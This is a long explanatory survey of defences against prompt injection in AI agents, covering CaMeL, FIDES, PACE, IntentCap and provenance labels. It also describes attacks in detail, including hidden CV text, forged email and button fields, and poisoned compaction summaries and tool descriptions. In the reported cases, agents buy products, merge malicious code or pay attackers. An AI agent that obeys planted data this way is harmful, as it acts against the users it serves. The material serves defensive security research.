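One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an assistant that ranks job applicants and answers questions about them. White text hidden in a CV could promote the CV's author, as in David C's example, or tell the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. A model that reads all the CVs together can be influenced by this text in how it treats the other applicants. It may also struggle with more than a few dozen CVs at once.

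Map-reduce suits this task because ranking means asking the same questions about each applicant. A model writes the criteria from the recruiter's request. A separate model then reads each CV and either gives it a score or fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree. The reduce step uses these values to select the best candidates.

Hidden text can still raise the score of the CV that contains it, but it can't change the other models' output about other applicants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a particularly good-looking CV would also get a higher score. The two cases differ because a recruiter can notice and question a visible lie but might miss white text. The recruiter can still check the few CVs that reach the shortlist.

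The assistant becomes vulnerable again if it summarises the shortlisted CVs with a model that reads them directly, because the job advertisement is public and an attacker can tailor a CV to reach the shortlist. Instead, a privileged model can write a template such as "This candidate has X more years of experience than the others". Quarantined models extract the figures from individual CVs, and a program calculates the difference. An injection can still falsify a figure, but the wording of the assessment comes from the template. The recruiter gets a more limited summary and may have to work to get a good template.

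### Fixing software bugs

In another case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a coding agent reads online documentation, installs packages and commits code. Documentation or third-party code could contain an injection that makes the agent write insecure code, import a malicious package or leak secrets. The safest design they could find uses a quarantined model to convert outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions. The agent sees only this list, so it loses the explanations and worked examples that make an unfamiliar library easier to use.

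They didn't measure the loss, but Jacob and colleagues tested a similar restriction on an agent that fixes bugs. The untrusted text was the bug report, which on a public project anyone can write or comment on. Their design has four stages:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores the code. It returns the category of bug, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspect regions, which it identifies by file number and line number.
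2. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses these values to write three possible plans for the fix.
3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent follows that plan on a clean copy of the code.

Jacob and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark. The undefended agent fixed 68.3% of the bugs and the defended one fixed 45.0%, a loss of about a third. They attribute the loss to the fact that a report's wording is important for working out what is wrong. In the attack tests, the injected instruction was to create an unrelated file. The undefended agent created it in 98.9% of cases and the defended agent in none.

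Designing the return values also took considerable testing. The privileged agent still reads the code itself, which the experiment treats as safe. Real projects often include code from outsiders, and an injection in a source file would bypass the arrangement.

### Comparing the patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because they doubt any single one will be enough for every threat or use. The CV assistant, for example, uses map-reduce for the ranking and a dual-LLM design for the summaries.

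| Pattern | Who reads the untrusted text | What may pass back | Influence blocked | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | No model reads tool results | Nothing | Tool results can't affect any call | Text pasted into the user's prompt can select the wrong menu item |
| Context minimisation | The model reads the user's prompt, which the software then deletes | The result of the query or action | The prompt can't directly shape the final reply | The prompt can affect the query and any summary that stays in context |
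| Plan-then-execute | The model that carries out the plan | Full tool results, after the plan is fixed | Text can't add a tool that isn't in the plan | Text can change open arguments and put private data in a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model for each document | A Boolean, number or other restricted value | Text can't affect the handling of other documents or instruct the reduce step | Text can falsify the answer about its own document |
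| Dual LLM | A quarantined model without tools | Variable names, and values of restricted types if the design allows them | Text can't add calls or give the privileged model instructions | Text can choose an address or file name, and can leak private data given to the quarantined model |

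## Tracking where each value came from

In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program from the user's request alone. Software then runs the program and makes its tool calls. As in plan-then-execute, an injection can't add a step. The program also shows which result goes into which later call, so software can trace the address in step 5 of the Bob example back to the meeting notes, which the dual-LLM pattern can't do.

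### From a request to a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL works this way. As Willison explains, a privileged model turns the user's request into a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The designers chose Python because language models already write it well. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```python
notes = search_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name = quarantined_llm("Name the document Bob asked for", notes)
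address = quarantined_llm("Find Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

These are the same five steps as in the dual-LLM version, but CaMeL's interpreter stores the value of `address` along with a record of which other values it came from. An ordinary Python interpreter would store only the value. By the last line, CaMeL's interpreter has recorded that `address` came from `notes`, so anyone who could edit the notes may have chosen the address.

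*CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds formal verification to CaMeL, describes each record as having two parts. "Sources" lists where the value came from, and "Readers" lists the people who may see it. CaMeL calls this record a capability, but it grants nothing by itself. In older computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and grants rights to it.

The rights come from policies, which are Python functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. A policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns either "allow" or "deny". In Willison's example, the policy always lets the agent read the latest email but lets it send email only to trusted addresses. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

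### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the general rule for their own system, FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. Every value $x$ has a label $\ell(x)$. A value $z$ computed from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the label

$$\ell(z) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

The symbol $\sqcup$, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each of its inputs. What that means depends on the kind of label:

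- For integrity, a value is trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.
- For confidentiality, the label is the set of people who may read the value. The join is the intersection of the sets, so only someone who may read every input may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the confidentiality rule without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the model has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent him the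 reply.

Now take the address for Bob's document, with a policy that the recipient must be trusted. Suppose that only the user can edit the contacts:

| | Address from the user's contacts | Address from an attacker's email |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the user's request | $\mathbf{T}$ | $\mathbf{T}$ |
| Label of the source | $\mathbf{T}$ | $\mathbf{U}$ |
| Label of the address | $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}$ | $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$ |
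| Result | The email goes out | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |

The calculation doesn't use the address itself, so the attacker gains nothing by making it look convincing. Data also keeps its label when it passes through the quarantined model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL in a small formal language, gives an example in which a quarantined model extracts a recipient from an untrusted email. The recipient is still labelled untrusted, and the injection can't change the subject or the body.

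If an outsider can edit the meeting notes, every address in them is untrusted, including Bob's real one, even if nobody has tampered with the notes. Looking the address up in the contacts helps only if the name comes from the user's request. If the name comes from the notes, the lookup result inherits their untrusted label.

The document's name is harder to deal with because the document Bob wanted is named only in the notes. A policy that required a trusted attachment would block the request. A confidentiality policy can help by allowing a document to be sent only to people with permission to read it. If an attacker swaps in the name of a confidential file, the email fails unless Bob already has access to that file.

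But the same policy can block an honest request. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, the fetched document inherits both the file's label and the label of the file's name, so only people who may read both the file and the notes can read it. If Bob never had access to the notes, the agent can't send him a file he is entitled to see.

### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

A CaMeL program is fully written before it runs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that its plan therefore can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES instead keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing earlier results.

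The model's output might depend on anything in its context, so its label has to be the join of the labels on everything it has read. Once the model has read one untrusted email, every later call it makes is untrusted too. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy again, and it has the same drawback.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If part of a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a named variable and shows the model only the name. The rest of the result stays visible. The model can then pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it reveals the text but makes the context untrusted from then on.

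Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and the second permits outgoing data only if all the recipients may read it. The second policy doesn't stop injections by itself, since planted text could still trigger a message, but it limits what the message can reveal. Developers can also set different rules for each argument. For example, they might require a message's recipient to be trusted but let its text come from a web search, which is very close to the strict reading of "cannot authorise".

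FIDES can also include a value's type in its label. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model returns true or false, and the planner inspects the answer. The answer is untrusted, but it contains only one bit, so a policy may accept it as grounds for creating the event. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. This is a workable solution to Narisetty and colleagues' meeting-request problem, although the sender still chooses the event's details.

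Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the restricted types. Not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. They had labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the result shows how well the checks work when the labels already cover every place the attacker can write.

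When nobody was attacking, the undefended agent completed 84% of the user tasks, averaged equally over the four settings. FIDES with its checks completed 50%, and an ordinary loop with labels but no hidden variables completed 42%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better, which widened FIDES's lead over the ordinary loop to 16 points. Many of the failures were intentional; for example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

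### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's published results show that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections succeeded within its threat model. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like 77% against 84% are unfair to separation defences, because the undefended agent acts without asking anyone, while the defended agent fails a task whenever a call would need a person's approval. Real products already ask people to approve many consequential actions, since the model isn't trusted to act alone. Labels let the software skip the approval request when a call clearly complies with the policy.

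They therefore counted approvals. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, also gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, and without any approvals it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

Neither measure includes the work of writing the policies. CaMeL's designers call this an important limitation, because users have to write and maintain them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies himself and is nervous about any design that needs ordinary users to think about them.

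### Influence without copying

Suppose the user tells the agent to read the latest email and, if it mentions the budget, to send Bob the message "Call me". The program contains a branch:

```python
if quarantined_llm("Does this mention the budget?", email):
    send_email(to=bob, body="Call me")
```

The recipient and the message both come from the user, so both are trusted and the call passes the policy. But whether the message is sent depends on a private email. Bob can therefore learn something about the email when the message arrives, and whoever wrote the email decides whether the message is sent, even though nothing from the email is copied into the call. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

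Errors can have the same effect. If an unexpected value makes the program stop halfway, someone who sees the early calls but not the later ones learns something about that value. The time a program takes can also reveal information.

The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working leaks of this general kind in its own system, one through an indirect dependency and the other through an error that the attacker triggers. It also discusses a timing channel, which the implementation mitigates. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which read information from a system's behaviour instead of its output.

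A blocked tool call can still leak private data. Dongol returned to the plan that gives a quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, this time with CaMeL-style tags. The machine-checked proof shows that the tags stop the reply from being sent, whatever the quarantined model does. But if the attacker can see refused requests and their arguments, those arguments can reveal the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in Dongol's formal model. Developers should therefore be careful about who can read an agent's error messages.

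FIDES doesn't claim to stop implicit flows. Its guarantee is a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the effect on stored data of one particular sequence of steps, and write $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ if two sets of stored data look the same to the attacker. Then

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

The same $g$ appears on both sides, so the definition compares only runs that take the same steps. It doesn't cover what the attacker learns by seeing which steps the agent took. A stronger property, non-interference, requires everything the attacker sees to be the same even when different secrets make the agent take different steps.

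To track implicit flows, the interpreter has to add the label of every condition that led to the current line:

$$\ell(z) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n) \sqcup \ell(c)$$

Here $c$ stands for those conditions. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks these dependencies. In the budget example, the whole email call would become untrusted because it is inside the branch, and the policy would block it or require the user's approval. The same would happen in the meeting-request task. Errors add more dependencies, because every line after a call that might fail depends on that call having succeeded.

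*The LLMbda Calculus* proves a non-interference theorem for its formal language, so the stronger guarantee is possible in principle. Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive for everyday agents because, after calling a tool that might read secrets, an agent could essentially no longer call any tool whose effects an outsider might see. They settle for explicit secrecy, as web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, did earlier.

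### Tying authority to the user's request

A trusted label shows that a value came from a good source, but not what the value may be used for. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and then open one issue in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs should be able to fill a spreadsheet, and perhaps the body of the issue, but it should never determine which repository the agent uses.

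Their prototype, IntentCap, divides an agent's permission for a call into fields, and each field may be filled from only one kind of source:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a downloaded skill file, supply the procedure.
- The tool's definition supplies the parameters it accepts.
- Tool results and files supply observed values, such as the figures in a table.

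A language model proposes a short-lived permission, called a lease. An ordinary program then checks that each field comes from the right source and that the lease doesn't exceed what the user authorised. A lease that names a repository must point to the words in the user's request that name it, so the checker denies a call to a repository that appears only in hidden PDF text. A lease to create an issue expires after one use, so an injection can't use it to repeat the call. If the user pastes in a document, the prototype doesn't let the document's text fill any field that determines what the lease permits.

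Bob's address would be an observed value under these rules, so it couldn't fill the destination field unless the user had authorised it.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. When they treated all four sources as one trusted context, the checker accepted 94% of the 3,823 events it should have denied, which suggests that separating the sources helps it refuse them. But replaying recorded events doesn't show how a live agent would behave, and the researchers leave end-to-end attacks and adaptive attackers to future work.

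Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine authority from the request with tracking of data. PACE is meant for agents whose planner itself reads untrusted text, such as tool descriptions and skills from a marketplace, so it can't rely on a clean program written in advance. It makes two checks immediately before each call:

- The path check builds a graph of how data has moved during the task. If the call is unsafe and a path leads to it from untrusted or protected data, PACE looks for the cheapest way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.
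- The effect check compares what the call would actually do with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. These limit the resource, the arguments, the budget and the expiry time, and text from the model can't create or widen them.

The graph depends on PACE recognising a value when it reappears. PACE compares each argument with values it has already recorded and looks for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, but it can miss text that has been paraphrased, translated or split.

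Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The AgentDojo results, which use the most successful group of attacks in each case, include their own test of CaMeL:

| Model | Measure | Undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attack success | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| | Task completion | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack success | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
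| | Task completion | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attack success | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | Task completion | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

These figures for CaMeL are much worse than the published ones and are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues set up the rival defences themselves, and results for such systems depend heavily on the policies. AgentDojo can also count an attack as successful when a policy blocked the call or when the attack changed only some text, as Costa and colleagues found when they inspected their own results. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, FIDES had a higher attack success rate than no defence with every model. That would be odd for a deterministic policy check, and it may be due more to the setup than to the design.

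PACE's results also call for caution because its formal guarantees apply to a strict version, while all the experiments used a looser one. The looser version can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the effect check accepts it. Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search on this version, which succeeded in none of 30 cases.

The researchers then switched the parts of PACE on and off over 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check alone cut attack success from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also cut attack success to zero and kept task completion at 64.6%. The full system completed 67.2% of tasks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it showed no unique security benefit over the reduced versions. Most of the useful protection in these tests therefore came from checking calls against the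 user's request, while the path check mainly blocked calls that the effect check then restored.

### Deployment by late 2026

Microsoft has put FIDES into Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May as experimental and opt-in. The documentation still describes it as experimental, and it works only in Python. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted according to the announcement, but as untrusted according to the documentation.

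The announcement describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The model may follow the instruction and read the file, but the file's contents have a private label, and the comment tool accepts only public data. The framework therefore blocks the comment or asks the user, depending on the configuration. By default, the main model works with a variable name and never receives the report's text.

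Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can use these labels when an experimental flag is turned on. It keeps one label for the whole context instead of one for each value, so its tracking is much coarser than CaMeL's. It enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server, and not yet for other MCP servers.

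Most MCP servers don't supply labels. Microsoft has released a gateway for experimenting with these servers, which sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. For every tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that carries labels from its arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft plans to propose a common format for labels and policies to the MCP community. Agents that work together need similar tracking, because an injection planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this kind of attack.

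## Forged, missing and lost provenance

FIDES and CaMeL derive a new value's label from the labels on its inputs, so they can't correct a label that was wrong to begin with. Somebody has to decide what label each email, web page and file gets when it enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. They expect deployments to fail over details such as which header or stretch of text a label covers.

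### Who assigns the first label

According to Microsoft's documentation, its Agent Framework lets the developer who writes a tool label each item the tool returns or declare one label for everything it returns. If the developer does neither, the result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. That suits a tool that only transforms text it was given, such as a summariser.

The developer also has to choose how much text each label covers. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender field, while the sender writes the subject and body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the sender field as trusted data and the subject and body as untrusted. "Trusted" here means only that the field correctly identifies the sender, who may still be an attacker.

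A single label for the whole email loses this distinction. If the email is labelled "untrusted", software can't use the sender field to enforce a rule such as "accept meeting requests only from my manager". If it is labelled "trusted" because the manager sent it, anything the manager forwarded from outside becomes trusted too.

Microsoft's example of a bug-sorting agent puts an issue's title, body and author into one item and labels the whole item untrusted. This is safe, but it means no policy can rely on the author's name. GitHub's labels are coarser still, so an outsider's text counts as trusted once a colleague pastes it into a private repository.

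### When a label is missing

Content with no label should default to untrusted, following the principle of fail-safe defaults, because developers will then notice that the label is missing. The agent refuses a call it should have made, someone complains, and the developer adds the label. If the default is trusted, the agent works normally until an attacker finds the unlabelled source.

Narisetty and colleagues are concerned that the deployed form of FIDES does the opposite. Microsoft's launch announcement supports their concern, though Microsoft also used it to ask whether a stricter default would suit people's agents.

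The documentation gives the stricter default for tool output but still treats an individual content item without a label as trusted. If the rule about inputs applies to a tool that fetches web pages, the text it returns would count as trusted whenever the user typed the address. A developer can't tell from the documentation which rule takes precedence, so it is safer to label every source explicitly and check the result.

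Both versions also default to public, the permissive choice for confidentiality. If a tool that reads payroll files has no label, the agent may post their contents in a public comment. The cautious default would be untrusted and private.

### Facts the agent trusts

Correct labels don't help if the system leaves the model to infer who wrote what. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and Largosoft published an attack they call agent data injection, which exploits this weakness. The attacker corrupts facts that the agent relies on to do the user's task, such as a sender's name or a button's identifier, instead of giving the agent a new task.

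They describe the difference formally. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the text that the attacker adds to $D_U$. Agent data injection succeeds when

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\; D_U \,\|\, D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\; D_U)\big)$$

The model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data, rather than part of $I$ as in an ordinary instruction injection.

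The cause is the way models process structured data. Tools usually return records in which punctuation shows where each field begins and ends. A parser applies strict rules to this punctuation, so once the tool has escaped the special characters, nothing in the body of an email can start a new field. A model instead infers the boundaries from how the text looks. If part of an email's body resembles a second email, the model may treat it as one, with whatever sender the attacker chose.

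An imitation field boundary doesn't have to be accurate to work. On GPT-5.2, punctuation that a parser would never accept as a boundary worked about as well as close copies of real ones. This makes the problem harder to fix than SQL injection, where software can look for the exact characters that matter.

### Attacks on real products

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on commercial and open-source agents:

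- **A false button.** A product review imitated the page's list of buttons and reused the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews tried to open more of them and bought the product instead. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which number the elements of a page in a predictable order.
- **A false author.** A comment on a GitHub issue imitated another comment by one of the project's maintainers. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, the agent ran the attacker's command. This worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.
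- **A false history.** The description of a proposed code change imitated the record of an earlier tool call that had fetched harmless code. The same three coding agents reviewed the harmless code and merged the malicious change.

Most of these products asked the user to approve the action, but the coding agents used the forged facts to justify it. The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because Atlas gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

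The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, which they can learn by inspecting the software if it is open source or runs locally. Formats that exist only on the vendor's servers are harder to recover, though the researchers extracted some from the models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi told The Hacker News in July that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. The outlet found no public report of anyone using the technique in a real attack.

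### How existing defences performed

The researchers first tested six models on their own: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 157 cases drawn from emails, calendars, GitHub comments, web pages and similar data. The attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases with JSON and in 33% to 100% of cases with web pages.

They then added 108 agent data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2:

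| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Software adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Dual LLM | 25.0% |
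| CaMeL, normal mode | Labels follow copied data | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit each call's name and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Labels also follow implicit flows | 0.0% |

AgentDojo's 935 ordinary instruction injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of these defences, and in 0.2% with no defence. A low success rate for those attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to forged data. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the instruction injections but none of the 108 new attacks, which contain no text that reads like an instruction.

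CaMeL is a research system built to track labels, but its normal mode did badly because a bug caused the same missing-label problem. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the program dropped the value's label, so untrusted data passed the policy checks.

Strict mode had an attack success rate of zero, but it completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent and 81.4% for Progent. The zero may overstate how well strict mode defends, since this attack works through the user's own task and an agent that can't complete the task gives the attacker fewer openings. The attack success rates count false final answers as well as false tool calls, so some successful attacks did harm through text alone.

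### Which separation designs stop forged data

Suppose the user asks the agent to send a document to the address in Bob's latest email, and an attacker's email contains a fake email from Bob.

- An action selector would be safe but couldn't do the task.
- Plan-then-execute and the dual-LLM pattern would both fail, because they leave the choice of address to the model that reads the emails.
- Provenance labels would work if software attached them to the real fields and the policy checked the recipient. The imitation sits inside the body of the attacker's email, so the address carries that body's untrusted label. Bob's real email needs a trusted label, or at least an endorsement, for the honest request to go through.

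Ordinary code can also do some of the reading. For example, it can pass the model only the emails whose sender field contains Bob's address, so that the model never has to determine who sent them. The harness also logs the tool calls it runs, so it could block the merge of a code change unless the log shows that the agent fetched the code. This wouldn't prove that the model had reviewed it.

Random identifiers require fewer resources and stop some attacks. On web pages, attack success fell to zero when the attacker didn't know the identifier, but returned to between 60% and 100% when the attacker guessed it. Random field names can't stop an attacker from adding a false entry to a list that the agent processes as a whole, such as a false transaction in a list it totals. Choi and colleagues also tried stripping punctuation from untrusted fields. This stopped most attacks but damaged web addresses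 and file paths, which reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about JSON data from over 80% to about 70%.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

Provenance can also disappear without a forgery. When a long session nears the model's input limit, the harness compacts it by having a model summarise the earlier turns. The summary mixes the user's words with text from documents and tool results, and doesn't reliably show which came from where.

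Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how compaction affects defences that derive permissions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they examined, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. A defence that determines the user's request from the latest user message will then read the summary. Under the earlier definition, compaction moves untrusted text from $U$ into $T$.

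The main test used Progent on AgentDojo. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about their spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user's request doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the user tells the agent to continue, Progent derives a new policy that permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

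Across 100 pairs of tasks and injections, the attack succeeded 31 times with Progent after compaction and 33 times with no defence. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking cases when the summary arrived as a user message, but in none when the same text arrived as a tool result.

These results apply to a modified version of Progent. Progent's own integrations derive the policy once per session, whereas Fei and colleagues derived a new one for each request. They made this change because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions when the policy was fixed at the first request, compared with 41 when the policy could change.

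### Instructions and plain data in summaries

The main test used GPT-4o mini to write the summaries. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, handled planted instructions much better. They flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it, and the policies then rarely included that account. But the two models seldom flagged an account number written as plain data.

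In the most worrying test, the user stated their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, compared with 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote it. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed that payment. When Fei and colleagues let a GPT-5.4 mini agent act on the summary and the policy written from it, the agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

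A mathematical result explains why better summaries won't solve this. Take one record in the conversation, such as the notice. Let $P_L$ be the distribution of everything the defence reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker did. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the resulting policy allows a call that uses the value in the record. If the defence sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote it, then

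$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Total variation distance (TV) is zero when two distributions are identical and one when they can always be told apart. If the attacker's notices look exactly like real ones, the distance is zero, and a defence that accepts 90% of real account numbers must also accept 90% of forged ones. A planted order to the model is easier to catch because landlords don't normally write orders to a model.

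### Keeping the user's own words

The remedy that Fei and colleagues propose is to give the agent and the defence different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the defence reads only what the user wrote:

1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a message authentication code, a short tag that only software with a secret key can produce.
2. At compaction, the harness copies all the tagged messages word for word and adds a further tag covering the complete list in order.
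3. Before a new policy is written, a checker verifies the tags and confirms that no message is missing. If a check fails, the policy permits no calls.

The list has to be complete and in order because an attacker could otherwise replay an old request or remove a cancellation. The tags matter when the records pass through files that the agent can edit. If the harness keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write, it doesn't need the tags.

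Fei and colleagues tested this on 40 attacked AgentDojo runs. Without the checker, the attacker appeared in 18 policies and the agent carried out 7 attacks. With it, the attacker appeared in no policies, and no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. A few policies still allowed a payment to the attacker because the user's request didn't specify the recipient. The user never stated Bob's address either, so preserving the user's words can't establish whether the address in the notes is genuine.

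OpenAI has made a simpler change to Codex. Since 15 October 2026, the model that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. The researchers tested this by inserting a false pending payment into a saved session's summary. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments to the attacker, and the later version approved none.

With label tracking, a single untrusted email would make the whole compaction summary untrusted. Microsoft says labels might instead be relaxed at compaction. That would be safe only if compaction removed the untrusted text, but in live tests Claude Code's summaries kept the attacker's account number in 19 of 20 sessions.

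### Text saved to memory

Text that an agent writes after reading untrusted content can later pass as the user's request. In Claude Code, a project instruction file that the agent can edit becomes a user message when the next session starts, which carries the problem from one session to the next. The prompt that an agent writes for a sub-agent also arrives as a user message.

Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Louck that once the agent has summarised a memory or a trusted tool has repeated it, no defence can reliably recover its origin from its content or history. The system therefore has to record the origin when it saves the text. They also cite evidence that models sometimes save permissions nobody gave, even without an attacker.

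The stored record needs protection too. Microsoft warns developers that restoring a session from an untrusted source is equivalent to accepting untrusted input, because anyone who can alter the stored conversation could change a message's role to a more trusted one.

### Malicious tool descriptions

Tool descriptions reach the model before a task begins, and an attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in its name or description. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, calls this tool poisoning. WebMCP lets websites offer tools to agents in the user's browser, so the attacker may be the owner of a site the agent visits. Google Chrome (2026) lists two main threats to these agents: tool descriptions with hidden instructions and tool results that contain injections.

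Tool descriptions are a problem for separation defences because the planner needs them to choose tools. The dual-LLM pattern keeps emails and web pages away from the privileged model, but not tool descriptions, so a malicious description can influence the plan. If a model also uses the user's request and the tool list to write the rules for which calls are permitted, the description can influence those rules too.

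Fei and colleagues tested a related case in which the attacker had registered a tool that appeared to suit the user's task. After compaction, the policy permitted the tool in 56 of 129 cases where the summary mentioned it, and in 4 of 63 where it didn't. Those four cases suggest that being in the tool list can sometimes be enough for a tool to be permitted. Preserving the user's messages wouldn't prevent this, because the model writing the policy still reads the list.

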